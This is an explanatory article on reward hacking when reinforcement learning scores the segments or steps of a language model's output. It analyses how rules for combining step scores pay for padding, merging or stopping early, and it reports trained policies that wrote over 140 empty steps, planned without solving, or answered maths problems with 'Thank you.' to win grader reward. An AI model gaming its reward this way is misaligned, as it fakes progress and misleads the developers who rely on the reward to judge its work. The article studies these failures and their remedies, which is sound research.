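# Length exploitation and reward hacking in reinforcement learning from structured or segmented rewards

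## What are structured rewards, and what does it mean to exploit them?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores for its own output rather than on finished texts to imitate. After the model answers a prompt, a rule or a second model gives the answer a number, called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. The simplest reward is one number for the whole answer. A structured reward instead scores parts of the answer, such as the steps of a calculation, the sentences of a summary, the items of a list, or the opening stretch that matches a reference text.

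Developers use structured rewards because a single score for a long answer gives little information about where the answer went wrong. But scoring an answer by its parts also gives a model new ways to raise its reward without improving the answer. It can write more or fewer parts, move their boundaries, or change their length.

### How reinforcement learning updates a language model

One round of training starts with a prompt from a dataset. The policy, which is the language model being trained, writes one or more responses. A response here means everything the policy writes for that prompt, including its reasoning. After scoring, the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than a baseline, such as the policy's average result. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the update as the product of the advantage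 and the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make the text it has just written more likely. The update therefore makes that text more likely in future if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Most recipes also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from a frozen copy of the model it started as.

A problem that a child could solve will do as an example. A pen costs 3 euros, Ana buys four and pays with a 20-euro note. How much change does she get? A good response has two reasoning steps and an answer:

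> Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 euros.
>
> The change is 20 − 12 = 8 euros.
>
> Answer: 8

Much recent work trains on such problems with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, estimates the baseline with a separate model, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO gets the baseline by sampling. The policy answers the same prompt several times (64 times in the *DeepSeekMath* runs), and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

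$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy tries the pen problem four times, getting the right answer, 8, twice and making a subtraction error twice. A rule gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the two right responses get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. Every token in a response (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) receives that response's advantage. So a pointless remark in a right response gets +1, and a correct first step in a wrong response gets −1. GRPO's loss also divides by each response's length, which separately affects how long responses become.

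*VeriGate* (2026) names two weaknesses of this scheme. GRPO gives every step of a response the same advantage, regardless of quality, and if all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Both are reasons to score each step, and *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of GRPO that does so. A second model scores each step, and the algorithm normalises these scores against all the step scores in the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of every step that ends at or after that token. In the pen solution, a token in the first step gets two scores and a token in the second step gets one, so the advantage depends on the number of steps as well as their scores.

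### What a reward can score

Reward designs differ in how much text one score covers and in what produces the score. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) treats these as separate dimensions, but the usual names for reward designs mix them up.

An outcome reward is one score for the whole response, usually for its final answer. It is called a verifiable reward if a fixed rule computes it, for example by comparing Ana's 8 with a stored answer or running a program against a set of tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained their R1-Zero model this way, with one reward for correctness and another for putting the reasoning between the right tags. They did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had observed that policies find ways around such models in large-scale training. A rule can also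 miss important differences, since a policy that guesses 8 earns the same reward as one that works it out. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace reward hacking in general to this kind of compression, in which behaviours of very different worth get the same score.

A segment is a contiguous part of a text that a reward scores or compares as a unit, such as a sentence, a list item or a reasoning step. A process reward model (PRM), for example, scores each reasoning step.

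Text does not come divided into steps, so someone has to decide where each step ends. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), shows little agreement on how to do this. Some systems assign values to single tokens, others merge neighbouring steps before scoring, and one places the boundaries according to a model's confidence. If a line break ends a step, the policy controls the number of steps because it writes the line breaks.

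PRMs also differ in what a step's score means. Liu and colleagues distinguish correctness scores, which rate whether a step is right, from value scores, which estimate how likely a correct final answer is from that point. If the pen solution included a useless line such as "12 is an even number", its correctness score would be high because the line is true. Its value score would also be high, because the chance of reaching 8 was already good and the line doesn't change it. Only a score for the *change* in the chance of success would be near zero, and a few recent PRMs measure progress in roughly that way.

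A generative grader is a language model that writes a verdict on a whole response or a single step. The training program then extracts the reward from that verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt that instructs the grader to ignore response length, so its writers evidently expected length to affect the verdict.

Researchers disagree about whether step scores are worth using in reinforcement learning. The scores work well for picking the best of many finished solutions. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison on the MATH benchmark, with 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, in which selection by a PRM reached 78.2% accuracy and selection by an outcome reward model reached 72.4%. The advantage is less clear in training, where Liu and colleagues report that PRMs are more prone to exploitation. They attribute this to noisy scores, perhaps caused by too little step-level annotation.

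### Four quantities that all go by the name of length

When a paper reports that a model's output "got longer", it may mean that the output has more segments, more tokens in each segment, longer reasoning overall, or a longer part that the grader reads. Some of these can easily change while others stay the same. In the table below, the grader reads only what follows the reasoning, and each row shows the pen solution with one change.

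| Change to the pen solution | Number of steps | Tokens per step | Length of reasoning | Length of graded part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut each step into two | up | down | same | same |
| Join the two steps into one sentence | down | up | same | same |
| Spell out each step in wordier sentences | same | up | up | same |
| Add "12 is an even number" as a step | up | slightly down | up | same |
| Explain the answer in two sentences after it | same | same | same | up |

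If a PRM replaced this grader, it would grade the reasoning itself, and the changes in the first four rows could then affect the reward. Splitting or adding steps to gain reward is step inflation, and merging or dropping them to gain reward is step reduction. Liu and colleagues cite reports of both in mathematical training, where some policies add correct but unnecessary steps and others write hardly any steps, without improving their answers in either case.

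In some real systems, the grader scores only part of what the model writes. For general questions, Guo and colleagues applied their helpfulness reward only to the final summary of a response, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. The reasoning could therefore double in length without directly affecting the helpfulness score. Their safety reward covered the whole response.

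*CoRe* (2026), which describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video platform, reports a less deliberate case. The reward came from a relevance model that received each rewritten query only up to a maximum number of tokens. In a pilot run, the policy added hedging clauses below the cap that named several things the user might have meant. These raised the reward because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores for overlapping words. The queries also grew past the cap, where extra text did not lower the reward because the relevance model never received it. A reward curve would not reveal this second kind of growth.

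### When is longer output exploitation?

Wang and colleagues distinguish between $r^*(x,y)$, which represents what the developers actually want from response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$, the reward that the developers can compute and use in training. They say reward hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards responses that score high on $\tilde{r}$ while $r^*$ gets worse. They also cite a stricter formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which requires expected performance on the true objective to fall. For questions of length, it is more useful to define reward hacking loosely, as gaining reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose, because padding should still count even though it often leaves accuracy unchanged.

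We can therefore test longer output by checking whether performance on the real task rises with it. R1-Zero is the best-known case that passes. During training, its average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer, with more checking and more attempts at alternative solutions. The reward did not directly depend on length. This correlation is only weak evidence that longer responses improved accuracy, but Guo and colleagues also report something closer to an experiment. After about 8,200 training steps, they raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and performance jumped. They don't describe a parallel run with the old limit, but the jump in performance is what one would expect if the added text helps the model solve problems.

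A model that passes the test overall can still produce wasted tokens as well as useful ones. For example, DeepSeek acknowledges that the finished DeepSeek-R1 reasons too long about some simple questions.

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports a clear failure in a task where the model names emotions in free vocabulary. The metric behind the reward ignored synonyms, so redundant words carried no penalty and each extra word was another chance to match the reference. The policy began writing long lists, which improved the score but were slower to produce and harder to read. That metric alone does not reveal the problem, so the "real task" has to include whatever else the output is for.

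*RLAR* (2026) compares sources of reward and finds that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than models whose rewards came partly from rules. The paper interprets this as a bias towards verbosity, which may well be right. But the difference in length alone is not evidence of exploitation. We would also need to know whether the longer outputs were better by some measure other than GPT-5's scores.

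Exploitation can also make responses shorter. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a policy rewarded only for the correct label cut its explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until little remained but "True" or "False", and its performance soon plateaued. The paper calls this reward hacking. The term fits if a moderator needs to read the reasons, because the policy has dropped part of its job. If only the label matters, the shorter output saves some computation, though the policy may never learn the harder cases.

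A related term, over-optimisation, describes the course of a training run rather than a specific trick. It occurs when further training raises the measured reward while true performance stalls or falls. Researchers plot the two against each other to find where they diverge. Early in a run, a high reward tends to go with real quality, but the link weakens as the policy starts producing kinds of text for which the reward was never a good measure of quality. One defence is to stop optimising the reward early. In the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, Guo and colleagues used the preference-based reward only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using it for longer led to hacking.

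All of this assumes a measure of true performance, and that measure is usually another rule. Three of the comparison models in *RLAR* scored 0.00 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems much like Ana's. The instructions asked for four hash signs before the answer, but the models had learned to put every answer in a box, as another benchmark requires. Their scores therefore reflect their formatting and don't show how well they could solve the problems.

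## How does the rule for combining segment scores decide what pays?

A process reward model scores steps one by one, so a rule must combine its scores into an advantage. Even if every step is scored accurately, the choice of rule alone can reward the model being trained for writing more steps, writing fewer, or stopping before it solves the problem.

### One list of scores under five rules

Suppose a response has four steps and a grader scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. The sum is 2.6, the mean is 0.65 and the minimum is 0.2.

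The policy can also move the boundaries without changing the reasoning. If it splits each of the first two steps in half and each half gets the original step's score, the list becomes 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7. If it merges everything into one step, the grader gives a single score, which we assume is 0.6. The table also includes two changes to the content, which are leaving out the weak third step and writing only the first step. The discounted sum multiplies each score by 0.9 once for every step before it. The last column subtracts 1 from every score before adding, as if the grader reported how far each step falls short of perfect.

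| Response | Sum | Discounted sum | Mean | Minimum | Sum of (score − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 2.6 | 2.29 | 0.65 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| First two steps split | 4.3 | 3.49 | 0.72 | 0.2 | −1.7 |
| Everything merged | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Third step left out | 2.4 | 2.19 | 0.80 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| First step only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The original response doesn't score highest in any column. Splitting steps scores highest under the first two rules, and stopping after a single step, with the problem unsolved, scores highest under the other three. A real grader may score half a step differently from the whole, so the sizes of these gains depend on the grader.

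### Sums

When step scores are summed, adding a step with score $s$ changes the reward by $s$, and splitting a step into $m$ pieces that each score $s$ adds $(m-1)s$. If the grader outputs probabilities between 0 and 1, even a step rated 0.05 raises the reward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Summation* that the range of possible totals therefore grows with the number of steps.

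Negative scores reverse the incentive. Each step then lowers the total, so an empty response, with a total of 0, scores highest. With mixed scores, the incentive depends on how likely the next step is to be right. If a right step scores +1 and a wrong one −1, another step raises the expected total only when it is more likely right than wrong. A policy that would probably get a hard step wrong therefore does better to stop or to write something easy instead.

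The last column of the table shows that subtracting 1 from every score is enough to switch from one case to the other. The subtraction reverses the order of the first three rows, even though the differences between step scores stay the same. In general, adding a constant $c$ to every score adds $cn$ to the total of an $n$-step response. This wouldn't change the ranking if all responses had the same number of steps, but a policy that decides when to end its response can increase $cn$ by taking more steps when $c$ is positive or fewer when $c$ is negative.

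The same problem exists outside language models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, notes that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delayed termination in tasks that end. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate this way, though it can still change which trajectory the agent prefers.

Discounting limits the total, but an extra step at the end still raises it if the step's score is positive. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a response whose steps all score 0.9 stays below a total of 9, however long it runs. An extra step at the beginning also pushes every later score back one place, which discounts those scores further. If $D$ is the old discounted total and $s$ is the new step's score, the new total is $s + \gamma D$, so the step raises the total only if $s$ exceeds $(1-\gamma)D$.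 For the response in the table, that threshold is about 0.23. Discounting also favors postponing a step with a negative score, since a later penalty weighs less.

If the only reward is 1 for a right answer at the last step, discounting favours short responses. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted reward at the first step is 0.73 for a four-step response and 0.48 for an eight-step one. But if the discount applies per step, the policy can avoid most of it by merging steps without using fewer tokens.

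Developers can combine step scores with a reward for the right answer, but if the step scores are summed, even a small weight can let them outweigh that reward. For example, if the right answer earns 1 and the steps have a weight of 0.1, twelve steps that make no progress but score 0.9 each add 1.08, more than the reward for solving the problem. With the same weight and scores no higher than 1, a mean or a minimum adds at most 0.1.

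All of this concerns raw scores. The step-scoring version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalises scores against the group before adding them, so a positive score means above average. Suppose the group's average stays at 0.65 because most of the scores come from other responses. Before division by the standard deviation, the first token of our response gets 0 without the split and +0.4 with it. Splitting the weak third step instead would give −0.45. So the policy still gains from more steps, provided the added steps score above the group's average.

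### Means and division by the number of steps

Averaging removes the payment for sheer quantity. If a response has $n$ steps with mean $M$, one more step with score $s$ moves the mean to

$$M + \frac{s - M}{n+1}$$

so the step pays if it scores above the current mean. It makes no difference whether the scores are positive or negative, because a constant added to all of them shifts every response's mean equally. There is also a ceiling. Repeating the 0.9 step forever would bring the mean close to 0.9 and no further.

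Averaging step scores still gives the policy an incentive to change the mix of steps. It can raise the mean by adding easy steps to dilute a bad one, by leaving the bad step out, or by merging steps if the grader scores the merged text above the old mean. Averaging can therefore lead to more steps or fewer, depending on which is easier for the policy and how the grader treats long steps.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained policies with a reward that contains such a mean:

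$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \cdot y$$

Here a generative grader marks $k$ of the $n$ steps as correct, and $y$ is 1 if its final verdict is that the answer is right and 0 if not. The weights ensure that a response with a positive verdict always scores higher than one with a negative verdict. Among responses with the same verdict, one wrong step lowers the reward less when the response has more steps. A failed solution with one wrong step out of four scores 0.30, while a failed solution with one wrong step out of eight scores 0.35.

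Even a difference of 0.05 can matter, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the group earns 0.30 and the other half 0.35, the advantages are −1 and +1, as large as those that separated right from wrong answers to the pen problem. When all the verdicts on a prompt agree, only the step fraction can distinguish the responses. Rahman and colleagues observed step inflation under this reward.

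They also tried dividing each step's own score by the number of steps, and there the incentive pointed the other way. In this design, which they took from earlier work, a correct step in a response with $K$ steps earns $1/K$ and an incorrect one earns $-1/K$. A fully correct response earns 1 in total whether it has one step or twenty, so the division might seem to make the number of steps irrelevant. But the algorithm then normalises and adds up these step rewards as in *DeepSeekMath*. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the step rewards in the group, the first token of a fully correct response gets

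$$\frac{1 - K\mu}{\sigma}$$

When most steps in the group are correct, $\mu$ is positive, and every additional step costs $\mu/\sigma$.

If a group contains only two responses, both entirely correct, and one has a single step while the other has four, the five step rewards are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The single-step response gets an advantage of +2 and the start of the four-step response gets −2, although both are correct. Rahman and colleagues gave this component a weight of only 0.2 alongside the final verdict, and solutions still collapsed into one step. They attribute the collapse to the undiluted reward of 1 for a lone correct step. Under the formula, subtracting the mean $\mu$ matters as much as the division, and the incentive would reverse in a group where most steps are wrong, because $\mu$ would then be negative.

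Both designs divide by the number of steps, but GRPO subtracts its baseline once per response in the first and once per step in the second. A per-step baseline can cause this bias even without the division, as Cheng and colleagues found when they subtracted the average step score of the other responses from each step's score.

### The minimum

Adding a step can never raise the minimum score, so splitting the 0.9 and 0.8 steps earns nothing, and extra easy steps cannot make up for an error. Cheng and colleagues adopted the minimum for their training method, PURE, because people who use PRMs to choose among finished solutions commonly rank each solution by its worst step. Their implementation approximates the minimum with a weighted sum in which low scores dominate. At the setting they used in training, splitting our example response would raise its score from 0.205 to 0.208, so a very small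 incentive to split remains.

Taking the minimum favours fewer steps. Merging our four steps raises the reward from 0.2 to 0.6, and leaving out the third step instead raises it to 0.7. Grader mistakes strengthen this bias. If the grader wrongly gives a low score to 5% of good steps, independently, a faultless response has an 81% chance of avoiding such a mistake with four steps, 66% with eight, and 36% with twenty. A policy can improve its odds by dividing the same reasoning into fewer, larger steps.

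Taking the minimum also leaves less to learn from each response. Improving the 0.7 step to 0.9 does not change the minimum, and a response with one step at 0.2 gets the same reward as a response with four of them. A mean or a sum would reflect both differences.

### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has an older answer to the question of how to pay for intermediate progress without changing what the agent ultimately wants to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add a reward for each move from one state to the next, without changing which policy is optimal, if that reward is a difference in potential. A potential $\Phi$ is a function that assigns a number to every state. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

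$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They also showed that other added rewards may lead to worse policies unless one knows more about the task, and they traced some well-known bugs in reward design to rewards that lack this form. In one such case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, repeatedly collecting a bonus for progress.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and a natural potential is the chance of reaching a right answer from there. Read the scores in our example as such chances, and let the chance before the first step be 0.5. With $\gamma$ equal to 1, the four steps earn +0.4, −0.1, −0.6 and +0.5. Each intermediate value enters the total twice, once added and once subtracted, so only the ends survive:

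$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})\big) = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0) = 0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$$

Splitting the first step in two doesn't change its total reward. If the chance of success is 0.6 at the split, the two halves receive 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to the original 0.4. A remark that leaves the chance unchanged receives 0. Making an error and then repairing it also adds up to 0, because the repair gains back only what the error lost. This last result depends on giving negative rewards for losses. If a developer rounds negative differences up to zero, perhaps to avoid discouraging the policy, every repair earns a reward, which indirectly rewards the errors that make repairs possible.

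The cancellation requires the scores to be differences of a single function that depends only on the text written so far. Our merged response doesn't meet this requirement. Its text is unchanged, so its final value should still be 0.7, but we supposed that the grader gives 0.6 once the boundaries are gone. If a grader's ratings change with the boundaries, the policy can gain or lose reward by moving them, even if training uses differences.

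*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the guarantee holds for any potential function, even an inaccurate one. A poor potential slows learning but doesn't change the goal. When the estimates are noisy, it matters how the training program computes the differences. If it estimates the value at each boundary once and uses that estimate for the steps on both sides, the noise cancels along with the value. If a model estimates each step's progress separately, its errors don't cancel, and the policy is rewarded every time it writes a kind of step that the model consistently overrates.

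*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the total for a trajectory of $T$ moves as $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second term is the same for all responses to a prompt, but the first depends on where the response ends, which the policy can influence. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every finished response to zero. In our example, finishing then receives −0.7, which brings the total to −0.5, the same as for every other response to the prompt.

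Even when step scores add up to the same total for every response, they affect when the policy receives credit, so they help an algorithm that updates each step separately. Standard GRPO compares only whole responses, so the shared total cancels and correctly shaped rewards would have no effect.

Some recent methods keep a score for the finished response. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned model of reasoning quality as the potential and sets it to zero for the bare prompt. The differences between successive potentials then add up to the model's score for the finished response, so intermediate states don't need to be scored and steps earn no separate reward. The policy can still increase its reward by raising that final score, and if the model gives long reasoning higher scores, longer reasoning will earn more reward.

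Discounting can also make the total reward depend on length. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, an idle step that leaves the potential at 0.8 receives a reward of $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.8 = -0.08$. If the algorithm discounts later rewards by the same factor, these penalties balance out over the response. If it adds the rewards without discounting them, each idle step lowers the total, which a developer may want. *SHAPE* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, makes the discount factor depend on length. The penalties would cancel exactly only if the total used the same varying factor.

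The theory's guarantee does not fully hold for any of the language-model methods that borrow it. *TACO* (2026) trains models to use tools. Its potential is whether the model would answer correctly if probed at a given point, so the reward for a tool call is the change in correctness it causes. The paper uses the theorem only to justify the form of the reward, because the probe only approximates the state's value and GRPO normalises the result. Normalisation can undo the cancellation. If an algorithm subtracts the group's average progress $\mu$ from each step, a response with $n$ steps loses $n\mu$, so its total reward depends on the number of steps again.

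*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs and can locate the first error in one. In the ideal scheme, steps before that error receive a positive reward, the error receives a negative one, and everything after it receives zero because the proof has already failed. The paper treats this scheme as a model of good credit assignment but claims no formal guarantee, because nobody knows the true chance of success at each state.

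### Who draws the boundaries?

A policy can exploit a per-step reward by splitting or merging steps only if it can affect where they begin and end. It has the most control when it writes the boundaries itself, as with line breaks or tags. Rahman and colleagues first trained their policy on 113,000 worked solutions to put each step between tags, and the reward formula counted the tags. The policy can easily put a whole solution between one pair of tags without changing the mathematics. The grader sometimes identified several implicit steps inside a single pair, but the formula still divided by one because it counted only the tagged step.

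Cutting at fixed token intervals removes most of this control. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cuts long responses this way, without trying to make segments match complete thoughts. In its main setup, the first two segments have 30 tokens each and the third has the rest, so every response longer than 60 tokens has three segments. If a program instead cuts every 30 tokens until the end, a policy can get another segment by writing 30 more tokens. This is harder than inserting a tag, but a policy that earns a positive sum of segment scores can still do it by padding. Padding near the start also changes which words fall into which segment.

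The same method defines a segment's advantage as the value at its end minus the value at its start, where value is the estimated chance of success. To estimate it at each boundary, the policy completes the solution several times, and the fraction of right answers is the estimate. The value at the end of the solution is the actual reward for the answer, so the advantages add up to that reward minus the initial estimate, regardless of the number of segments. With the nine completions that Guo, Xu and colleagues used for short problems, an estimate can have a standard deviation of up to 0.17, so one segment's apparent progress may be mostly noise.

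For short problems, they placed segment boundaries based on the model's uncertainty. A token counts as a cutpoint if the policy gave it a probability below some threshold, and a segment ends after every fifth cutpoint. The idea is that the chance of success changes mainly where the policy could have continued differently. The policy influences these boundaries only indirectly, through its probabilities. As training makes it more confident, cutpoints should become rarer and segments longer, even if nothing rewards that change. Measuring uncertainty with a separate, frozen model would stop this drift, though the policy could still create boundaries by writing words to which the frozen model assigns low probability.

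On GSM8K, with a model of 1.1 billion parameters, cutpoints gave higher accuracy than either line breaks or three fixed-length segments, and required fewer completions. Ending a segment after every second cutpoint worked slightly better than after every fifth, and much better than after every hundredth. These experiments didn't test whether a policy can manipulate the boundaries. Segments also explain only part of the full method's gain over GRPO, from 45.7% to 56.7%, because restricting GRPO's updates to low-probability tokens, without segments, raised its accuracy to 53.6%.

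When a sentence splitter divides a reference text, the policy can't control the reference boundaries because they are set before it writes anything. RLPT, which trains a policy to continue existing documents, divides them this way. The policy still controls how much it writes and where it stops. If the same splitter also divides the policy's own text, the policy can create another segment by using a full stop instead of a semicolon.

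## What have models done when their reasoning steps are scored?

Depending on the formula for combining step scores, a policy can be expected to pad its reasoning, merge steps or stop early. Policies trained on mathematics problems have done all three. They have also scored well by exploiting what the grader fails to detect, which can't be predicted from the formula.

### Padding under summed scores

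Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained several small models with PPO on mathematics questions. The policy received a reward of 5 for a correct final answer, plus a score of at most 1 from a process reward model (PRM) for each step it wrote. Six steps scored near 1 therefore added more reward than a correct answer.

Adding step scores to the reward left Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct less accurate than it was before training. The model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training and 30.6% after training that rewarded only correct answers. With step scores added, its accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training questions and fell further in later passes. Over the same period, its responses grew much longer in both tokens and steps.

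In one response, the policy earned a total reward of 146.42 by writing many short steps. No step can earn more than 1, so it must have written more than 140. The question asked for the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, and continued until its steps were single words or emoji.

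The PRM gave the poor late steps low scores, such as 0.13 for a step containing only the word "nothing" and 0.12 for one containing only "ready". But those scores were still positive, so each of these steps added to the policy's total reward. The PRM scored early steps much higher, giving 0.98 to a step that contained no mathematics. This may be due to how Gao and colleagues labelled their training data. They had a 7-billion-parameter model continue each partial solution eight times, and they labelled the latest step correct if any of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Under that rule, an empty remark counts as correct whenever the problem is still solvable.

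They also tested the reward without any training, by editing correct solutions and comparing the totals. Adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a step from the middle raised the total. Both edits still raised it when each step carried a constant penalty. With length normalisation, a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough could still score above the original.

### Clip and Delta

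Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies that limit what a response can earn from its steps. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $r_k$ and then removes anything above zero:

$$r^{\text{clip}}_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With a well-chosen threshold, most steps earn exactly 0 and only bad ones lose anything. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. In a response with $K$ steps,

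$$r^{\text{delta}}_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no score of its own because the reward for the final answer already covers it.

With Delta, a good step just before a bad one earns a large positive reward, but it gets no extra credit for the mistake that follows. The algorithm credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones, and in that sum every score except the step's own cancels. The table shows these credits, without the reward for the final answer, for the earlier example with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7 and a threshold of 0.7.

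| Credit for each step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Clip | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, the first step gets 2.6 mostly because three more steps follow it. Delta and Clip both remove that effect, but Clip also passes the weak step's penalty back to the good steps before it. Applying Clip and then Delta penalizes only the weak step.

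Delta's differences cancel much as the potential differences of Ng, Harada and Russell do, except that the first step's score remains in the sum. The policy chooses its first step, so it can still gain by choosing one that the PRM scores highly, and the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same doesn't apply. However, this gain can't exceed 1, and a right answer is worth 5. Clip favours fewer steps, as any sum of negative scores does.

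The next table gives the MATH accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model under each reward. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most likely next token, and "sampled" means it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Right answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus an outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
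| Plus summed step scores (first pass) | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Plus normalised step scores (second pass) | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Plus normalised step scores (fifth pass) | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Plus Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the damage. Clip and Delta prevented it, but most of their benefit came from preventing that damage. The best combination beat rewarding only correct final answers by 0.9 points with greedy decoding and 1.2 points with sampling.

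Gao and colleagues repeated that comparison on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the combination scored higher on every measure except the greedy accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model. The strongest model they trained had little room to improve, and its greedy accuracy on MATH went from 83.30% to 83.38%. Its sampled accuracy rose from 52.8% to 81.2%, mostly because the starting model had a defect that tended to make it produce strange characters when sampled.

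### Letting the worst step decide

The PRM that Cheng and colleagues used was trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step of a solution as right or wrong. Despite these better labels, when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems with summed step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. A version that also rewarded correct answers collapsed at the same point. By training step 80, the average score on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before this training.

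The policy had learned to plan without solving. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric fractions, it wrote seven headed steps that recommended identities and promised to combine the results, but it never calculated a value. This PRM could give negative scores, so adding a step did not always raise the reward, but a plan contains little that can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues traced the cause in a response with three planning steps followed by six solving steps, some of them mistaken. When credit was calculated by summing scores, it was positive for every planning step and negative for every solving step, so the update made planning more likely and solving less likely. When credit was based on the minimum score instead, the update lowered the probability of all nine steps and lowered that of the first wrong step the most.

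Training with the minimum step score stayed stable for more than 200 training steps. At training step 270, the reward from the process reward model (PRM) rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy began answering mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually ended this way.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this failure to the PRM's architecture. The PRM processes text from left to right, so it scores each step using only the question and the text so far. When it scores "Thank you.", it has no information about whether a solution follows, and the words contain no error. That explanation seems right, but the formula also contributes. Because it uses the lowest step score, one harmless step can outscore a real attempt that contains a mistake.

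*Stop Summation* approximates the minimum step score with a weighted sum, which behaves more like an average at high temperature settings. In runs of 230 training steps on Qwen2.5-7B that also used some known answers, the highest temperature still raised the average benchmark score from 38.6 to 42.8. The adopted setting raised it to 45.6, and one even closer to a true minimum raised it to 42.8. The exact minimum may therefore matter less than the paper's title suggests, and avoiding the early collapse may only require a total that doesn't grow with the number of reasoning steps.

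Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3 both when trained with the PRM alone and when trained with known answers alone. Cheng and colleagues report 49.3 for the PRM, but the five scores behind that figure average 48.3. Training with the PRM reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the steps. However, both averages come from the best checkpoint saved during each run. Every run with the PRM alone later collapsed, so a developer would have to stop training in time to get this result, and would need some problems with known answers to tell when.

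### Known answers for a tenth of the problems

To fix this, Cheng and colleagues recommend adding a few known answers. They kept the step scores for all 8,000 problems and added a verifiable reward for about 800 of them. Training was then about as stable as with known answers for every problem. Replying "Thank you." is no longer rewarded on a tenth of the prompts, and the policy gets no indication of which prompts those are.

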